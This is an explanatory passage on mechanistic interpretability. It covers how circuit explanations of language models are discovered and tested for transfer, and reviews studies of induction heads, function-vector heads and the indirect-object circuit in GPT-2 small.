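# Do circuit explanations of language models hold beyond the prompts they were found on?

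## What a circuit explanation claims and how its reach is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Training sets the network's parameters, but nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to predict what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover such procedures from the network's internals. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, which names the parts of a model that carry out a task and describes what each part does. Researchers usually look for a circuit on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts generated from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, numbers or objects. They then test the circuit on more prompts from the same templates. Users of deployed models do not write from templates, so the value of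 a circuit explanation depends on how well it applies to other prompts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all circuit studies of language models concern transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

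h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the initial vector, and every other term is the output of one attention module or one MLP. Because the terms are added together, it makes sense to ask what each one contributes. But the terms are not independent, because each module computes its output from the stream after earlier modules have added to it.

An attention module consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for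 every token in the vocabulary. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the model gives the first token e^d times the probability of the second.

OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, has long been the usual model for circuit studies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested it on indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". The logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one) averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

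### From a task to a circuit

To define a circuit, researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, typically heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to a later one if the first one's output enters the second one's input. Because all the components share the residual stream, the graph has many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges that supposedly performs the task. Wang and colleagues selected 26 heads. They also proposed a mechanism, or computation, in which the heads find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. This three-step account could be wrong even if the list of heads is right.

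The search starts with a task, which here has no formal definition. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a dataset stands in for it. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues used openings like "The keys on the cabinet", which call for "are". Each prompt has a counterfactual partner that differs in the detail under study, here "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The choice of partner determines what the circuit has to explain. Both openings need a verb next, so any component that only registers that a verb is due behaves the same on both and is left out of the explanation.

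The next step, activation patching, takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs the original prompt and the counterfactual prompt, storing every activation from each, and then reruns the original with one component's activation replaced by its counterfactual value. If the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" falls from 4.0 to 1.5, the component scores 2.5. This swap tests whether the component is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse swap, which restores one original activation in a counterfactual run and tests whether the component is sufficient. Path patching applies the swap to a single route between components and leaves a component's other outputs unchanged.

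Patching tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's loss. The estimate is wrong when the gradient is near zero at the original prompt but a full swap would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged gradients at several points between the two prompts, and got more faithful circuits on several of their six tasks.

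Even exact scores mislead when components stand in for each other. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. If the first rock had missed, the second would have broken the bottle anyway, so the first throw seems to have made no difference. In GPT-2 small, the heads that normally copy the answer to the output scored 0.14 by ordinary patching, while their backups, which take over when the main heads fail, scored 0.74. Holding later components fixed so that they could not compensate raised the main heads' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

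The researcher then averages each edge's score over the dataset and adds edges, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit performs well enough on held-out prompts. Averaging can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues give 80 percent of the model's performance as the customary minimum. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85 percent with 1 to 2 percent of the edges. The algorithm ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), instead starts with the whole graph and deletes edges whose removal hardly changes the output. Repeated runs of circuit discovery keep partly different edges.

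To check the selection, the researcher ablates everything outside it, which means removing the information those components carry. Zero ablation sets their activations to zero, mean ablation replaces them with an average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces them with their values on another prompt. Most researchers prefer the last two because zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference prompts and keep what stays constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, an indirect-object circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next when the researcher uses zero ablation, but it can omit them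 under mean ablation, which leaves that information in place.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each ablated head with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The ablated heads therefore still carried information about the template's grammar while the circuit was being tested. On another template that information is different, so a change in score can come from that difference rather than from the circuit.

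### Faithfulness scores

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. Rai and colleagues use the common normalized formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and C is the model with only the circuit intact. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit, the score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference lost when everything is ablated.

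The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Models contain components that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small and guessed that they reduce the loss when the model is wrong. A circuit that omits these components can overshoot the full model's logit difference. At a logit difference of 4.7, the circuit in the example would score 1.2, which is as far from the full model's behavior as a score of 0.8. A circuit that does worse than the fully ablated model, say 0.15 against 0.5, scores −0.1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that two summary scores in a standard benchmark, both computed over circuits of increasing size, treat overshoot differently. Overshoot raises the first, the area under the faithfulness curve, but counts as error in the second, the area between the curve and 1.

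Barez and colleagues warn about a small denominator, which is the gap between the full model's performance and the ablated model's. Suppose the full model scores 0.7 on some prompts and the ablated model 0.5. A circuit at 1.0 then gets a score of 2.5, although it differs from the full model by only 0.3. Variants that the model handles badly will therefore produce extreme scores, so a study of transfer has to report the model's own performance on each variant. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports extreme scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

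Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. In the example that gives 3.3 / 4.0, or about 0.83, which is close to the normalized score because the ablated model does so poorly. If the ablated model had reached 2.0, an empty circuit would score 0.5 on the plain ratio and 0 on the normalized one. The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. If the model reaches 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit reaches 3.2 and 0.5, dividing the averages gives 0.90, but averaging the two ratios gives 2.9. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in two different studies. The metric m in the normalized formula can also differ. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), m is the logit of the correct result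 divided by the highest logit of any token.

Some measures don't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full output distributions of the model and circuit, p and q, by summing p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If a circuit kept "Mary" 3.56 ahead of "John" but ranked "the" far above both, the logit difference would not reveal the error, but the KL divergence would be large. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead measures how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model from a set of candidates, including when the model is wrong.

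A faithful circuit can do the task alone, but that doesn't show that the intact model depends on it. To test whether it does, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the model has backups for the circuit, performance may barely drop.

### Overlap between circuits

When researchers have one circuit for each of two variants, they often compare the circuits' edges using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so their similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two random selections of 5 percent of a model's edges would be expected to score only about 0.03. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 400 scores 0.25.

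Measuring how much two circuits overlap is a poor substitute for running each on the other's task, because overlap is the same in both directions and performance may not be. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit that names the country for a capital with one that names the category for a thing (diamonds are gems). The Jaccard similarity of the two circuits' components was 0.58. The category circuit, which is much larger, had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories.

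### What it means for a circuit to hold

Saying that a circuit "holds" on new prompts can mean that the same components matter there, that the circuit alone still reproduces the model's behavior, or that the model performs the same computation. A toy model shows how some of these can be true without the others. It completes two-name sentences with a head D, which marks the name that has occurred twice, and a head P, which copies the unmarked name to the output. On the original template, D and P alone have a faithfulness of 1.

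If a long clause is inserted in the middle, D's mark might reach P only through a relay head, R. Ablating D or P would still ruin the answer, so the same components would matter. But the circuit of D and P would be much less faithful because it lacks R.

Alternatively, if the names were in lower case, D might be inactive while another head, E, marked the repeated name in exactly the same way. The computation would be the same, but the original circuit would fail because D would no longer matter and the circuit doesn't include E. A larger circuit of D, E and P would be faithful on both spellings, even though a different head detects the repeated name in each.

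Finally, suppose that in a template where the answer always comes first, D marks whichever name comes second. D and P both matter, and together they score a perfect 1. But the computation has changed from "drop the repeated name" to "drop the second name", and the change would only show on a prompt that put the repeated name first.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that indirect-object circuits in several languages share components but pass language-specific signals between them. Patching scores and Jaccard similarity give evidence about whether the same components matter, and faithfulness on the new prompts measures whether the circuit still reproduces the model's behavior. To support a claim about the computation, researchers need to intervene on what the signals contain. In an interchange intervention, for example, they move an activation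 from one prompt to another and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

### The changes researchers have tried

To test transfer, Rai and colleagues find one circuit on variant i and another on variant j, then run both on fresh prompts from variant j. If the circuit found on j (the native circuit) scores 0.90 and the one found on i (the imported circuit) scores 0.55, the shortfall is 0.35. They count a failure only when the shortfall exceeds the variation from resampling the test prompts. Comparing against the native circuit makes the test fair, because a low score for the imported circuit means little on a variant where no circuit of that size does well.

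The changes themselves range from a new name in the same slot to prose that no researcher composed.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Slot fillers | other names, or single letters in place of names |
| Word order | "John and Mary went" for "Mary and John went" |
| Template | a sentence about a letter in place of one about a shop |
| Length | three people in the story, or an added clause |
| Number format | "twelve plus thirty" or a line of code for "12 + 30" |
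| Language | the same sentence in Spanish |
| Natural text | a passage from a book or a web page |

Some of these tests have become routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes paraphrases and added distractors, which should not change a circuit's score, and swapped names and roles, which change the right answer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, no set of tests can cover them all, and the paper suggests that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible. Natural text is also hard to test on, because the usual patching methods require a counterfactual prompt that aligns with the original token by token, and ordinary sentences do not come in such pairs.

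## Induction heads: from repeated random tokens to ordinary text

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. Researchers identify these heads by testing models on repeated strings of random tokens, which don't resemble real prompts. Even so, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the same heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input. Later studies have examined the heads on web pages, translation and tasks taught by example, and the original account has needed substantial revision.

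### A circuit of two heads

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and moves a third vector, the value, from those positions to the current one.

Suppose a text about Mr. Dursley has just reached "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the current token is the second "urs" and the right continuation is "ley". The circuit produces it in four steps:

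1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds the information "the token before this one was *urs*" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query that encodes "urs".
3. The induction head's key at the first "ley" carries the information from step 1, so it matches the query, and the head attends to that position.
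4. The value at that position encodes "ley", and the head's output raises the logit of "ley".

Where the induction head attends depends on the token before "ley", not on "ley" itself. The circuit therefore needs two layers, because a head in the first layer has access only to each position's own token. As expected, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives more direct evidence for step 1, from models with 127 million parameters trained on English. Removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

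Even this simple behavior may have more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version that uses token positions. An early head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, then the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### Why the test uses random tokens

On ordinary text, a head can seem to do induction when it doesn't. After "Mrs." it might attend to an earlier "Dursley" because surnames tend to follow titles. A random sequence has no such patterns, so when it repeats, only the repetition makes the next token predictable. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

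The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call it the induction score and compute it on 50 random tokens, r_1 to r_50, followed by a second copy of the same 50:

score = (1/50) × Σ a(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Here r′_i is the i-th token of the second copy, and a is the attention weight from it to the token that followed its match in the first copy. A head that always puts 90 percent of its attention on that following token scores 0.9. For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output into its direct effect on every logit, keep only the increases, and compute the attended token's share of them, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

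In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models had a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But a high score doesn't mean the model depends on the head. Zero-ablating the top head clearly hurt copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 models. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. The number of induction heads also depends on the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate module for copying copied better than ordinary models, but had only 4 induction heads on short random sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

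Olsson and colleagues described the rule as applying regardless of what A and B are, but they left the most and least common tokens out of their scores. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of tokens matters, using the open Pythia models. In their literal sequence copying task, a prompt might be "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids", and the right continuation is "node". The models could do this with random token orders that they are unlikely to have memorized, but they did worse when the tokens were rarer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models neither recite their training data nor run a symbolic algorithm that works on any symbol.

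The drop in accuracy limits what the circuit can do, but it is not evidence of a different circuit. The same heads could compare tokens in the same way but fail more often because the model has learned poorer vectors for rare tokens. When some of the same researchers later extracted copying circuits for rare and for common tokens, the circuits had different edges but seemed to perform the same computation.

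### The case for in-context learning

People use "in-context learning" for two different things. In the more common sense, also called few-shot learning, a prompt contains several solved examples of a task, and the model then solves a new one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader sense, in which a model learns in context if it predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their in-context learning score is

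loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. A typical value after training was about −0.4, which means that correct tokens at position 500 were on average (by geometric mean) about 1.5 times as probable as those at position 50.

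They gave six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. The first is timing. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads appeared abruptly, and in the same window the improvement between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Something else could have formed in that window and caused the improvement, so they also intervened on the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key of the position before it:

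new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_{j−1}

In the modified architecture, each attention head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, using a weight learned for that head. The mixing gives the head information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply, so even one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they did without the change. Olsson and colleagues note that this result suggests induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A large model could still have other mechanisms for it.

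The ablations are the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once to record all attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and one head's output set to zero. They did this in small models, with at most six layers. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In those with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence that they were the main cause only suggestive, since removing a head can also disturb an MLP that reads from it. They ran no ablations on the larger series, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because of the compute required.

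For the large models, the case rests mostly on the timing and on three weaker arguments. First, some induction heads in a large model also do more abstract things. Second, the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues worked out from the weights of small models could plausibly match abstract features as well as tokens. Third, the training curves of small and large models look alike. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows.

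| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

After the abrupt change, the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The two models differ greatly in what they can learn from a few examples, so the score must leave out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

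The paper's examples of abstract behavior bear most directly on ordinary text. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens. During translation between English, French and German, this head also attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Its copying score was only 0.20, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. Another head, which scored 0.94 on prefix matching, could classify lines of text. Each line followed one of four patterns, such as a month and an animal or a color and a fruit, and ended in a number that labeled the pattern. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. Across similar problems, the head put about 65 percent of its attention in correct places.

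These heads pass the random-token test and do something else on ordinary text. But Olsson and colleagues picked them as examples and did not ablate them, so the cases show what an induction head can do, but not how common this behavior is or whether the model's answers depend on it.

### The simple account on web text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two-head mechanism on ordinary text in more detail, using the method described in its *Causal Scrubbing*. Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter for the behavior. The researcher applies resample ablation to all of those, and if the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The replacement activations can come from any other text, so the method needs no matched pairs of sentences.

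The companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied this to a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The test data came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The researchers evaluated the model only after tokens where a simple induction rule generally predicts better than word-pair frequencies do. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads were given a different text than the rest of the model. A complete account of what the induction heads use should recover all of the 0.053 difference.

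The simple account claims that the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their values only from the attended token, and their keys only from a previous-token head that always attends one position back. Imposing all three claims at once recovered 35 percent of the difference, leaving the loss at about 0.194. Imposing only the claim about values recovered 90 percent, only the claim about keys 79 percent, and only the claim about queries 51 percent.

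The researchers then extended the account step by step.

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 86% |
| Gives the previous-token head two modes, typical and atypical | 89% |

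Each change covers something the simple account left out. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to copies of the current token and so transform its vector before the induction heads read it. *What Survives the Reset* found a similar arrangement in its English-trained models, where the induction heads' queries came through the first MLP and a head that attends to its own position. Adding the last three tokens allows longer matches, so a match on "D", "urs" counts for more than a match on "urs" alone. The previous-token head also does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, the head at "ve" skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at periods and the word "to".

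A looser version, which left the previous-token head and the three other first-layer heads intact, recovered 91 percent. The researchers preferred the more specific accounts even though they scored slightly lower, because an account that leaves more of the model intact explains less about how it works.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a more favorable result for the simple account in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the attention scores with idealized ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and including two-token matches recovered another 10 points. This test replaced only where each head attends, while the causal scrubbing also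 restricted what feeds into the queries, keys and values, so the 65 percent doesn't contradict the scrubbing result of 35 percent.

The heads still match and copy on web text, but they use more of the context to find the match than the four steps suggest. The 89 percent figure applies only to a two-layer model, at positions after tokens where induction tends to help. The recovered share was lower across all tokens, and the researchers thought the heads probably do other things besides induction.

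Longer matches are useful in ordinary text because a token such as "the" or "New" has often been followed by several different tokens, so matching that token alone doesn't settle which one to copy. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit with less sharply focused attention can combine evidence from partial matches of different lengths instead of relying on strict matching. Older statistical language models did much the same when they had never seen an exact phrase. The proof constructs such a circuit, so it shows that the architecture permits this behavior but not that a given trained model has learned it.

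*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from larger models, though mainly on synthetic sequences. Ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm in any of the three models.

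### Copying words instead of tokens

Models can also copy meaningful text by a route that never shows up in tests on random tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

To find these heads, the researchers use words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt has a string of random tokens followed by the word, and then repeats the string up to the first token of the word. In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace everything in the first half. The researchers patch one head's activation from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the word, and measure how much the probability of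 "ax" rises. The next token after that position is "w", so a head that helps predict "ax" from there is probably carrying the whole word. For ordinary induction heads, also called token induction heads, they measure the effect on the next token in random sequences.

The two rankings had little overlap. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, and concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. But some heads do a bit of both, such as the third-best token copier in Llama-2-7b, which also attends to the ends of words.

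Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the top heads of each kind while the models worked through lists of ten words, which they had to translate, copy or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | No effect |
| Copying English words | No effect | No effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Mostly intact | Accuracy drops |

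Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but ablating token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. The separation between the two kinds of heads was also weaker when the researchers restricted the lists to single-token words.

English words are still copied after either ablation because both routes can copy them. Someone who identified the token heads on random sequences and then ablated them on lists of English words might wrongly conclude that they have nothing to do with copying, because the concept heads would still copy the words. The loss is visible on longer passages. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot".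 They chose 32 because it showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples illustrate what the concept heads do but don't measure how often they take over.

They also tested what the concept heads transmit. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run where it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the first word, such as the Chinese word for "child" when the Spanish word meant "child". The heads apparently carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages. Because this is an interchange intervention, it is better evidence about the computation than the attention patterns of the translation head in Olsson and colleagues' paper.

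### What few-shot learning depends on

Many researchers had attributed language models' ability to learn from few-shot prompts to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads. These few heads process the examples in a prompt and produce a function vector, which is a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even on a prompt without useful examples.

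To find the heads that produce it, the researchers first average each head's activation over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt about opposites might pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold". Finally, they insert the averaged activation into the shuffled prompt:

function-vector score = f(shuffled prompt, with the head set to its task average)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

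Here f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. A high score means this head alone moves the model some way toward the right answer, even though the examples no longer show what the task is.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction score and a function-vector score, then compared the top 2 percent of heads on each. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores were still correlated: function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and vice versa.

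That correlation affects the ablations. On 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than removing random heads. The researchers then repeated the ablations but spared any head in the top 2 percent of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads for few-shot learning had therefore come from heads that were also function-vector heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

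The order reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Induction heads help a model use a long text, but they matter little for learning a task from ten examples, at least in the larger models tested.

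The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their causal effect on few-shot prompts but select induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using different tasks for selection and testing, but all of those tasks were few-shot. Their result is strong evidence that the random-token test picks out the wrong heads for explaining few-shot learning, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that few-shot learning is some abstract kind of induction.

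*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of the most influential heads in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J are induction heads. Others attend to the example answers in few-shot prompts, as induction heads do, but show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and suggests that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that large models use a fuzzy version of induction. If heads can do that without passing the random-token test, their hypothesis might be partly right about the computation even though their definition misses many of the heads that perform it.

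Feucht and colleagues found a related split between two kinds of heads in translation. Patching function-vector heads from one translation prompt into another changed the language of the output but not its meaning, while patching concept heads did the opposite. The two kinds overlap, since in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

Induction heads might also help models develop few-shot learning during training, even if the finished models don't need them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and kept rising afterward. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head shifted from function-vector to induction. Yin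 and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads after training can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

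## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its failures on its own prompts

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model, and several have used it to examine how much the usual tests can show. Some found that the circuit and the full model give different outputs on certain sentences built from the original templates.

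### Seven kinds of heads

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of these prompts. To find the circuit, they worked backward from the output, using path patching to identify the heads that change the logits directly, then the heads those depend on, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

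| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
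| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the answer when the name movers are missing |

Together the groups carry out the three proposed steps: find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. On average, the name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the right name. They also copy names in general. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

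Two of the four induction heads also pass the random-token test, but they function differently here. Their output signals to the S-inhibition heads that "John" is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position rather than a name. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. With unrelated names in the original positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right repeated name but reversed positions, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

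logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is right, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it is reversed. In practice, the model drops the repeated name mainly by ignoring the name at a particular position. This result comes from an interchange intervention, so it is evidence about the computation itself.

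### Three tests by the circuit's discoverers

The first test, faithfulness, measured how closely the circuit running alone matched the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit fell 0.46 short, recovering 87 percent of the difference. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others, came within 0.1 of the model's figure. The faithfulness test therefore gave no reason to include the other 13 heads.

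The second test, completeness, did give one. The researchers removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, then compared the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing a set of heads K from each should reduce their performance equally. For the 13-head circuit, the effects differed because the full model still had backup heads. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was small when K was a random set or a whole group of heads. But a greedy search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

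The third test, minimality, required each head to matter after the removal of some set of other heads, which the researchers chose separately for each head. Every head passed, changing the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. The two weakest were backup heads, which changed it by only 0.04 after the name movers and negative heads were removed.

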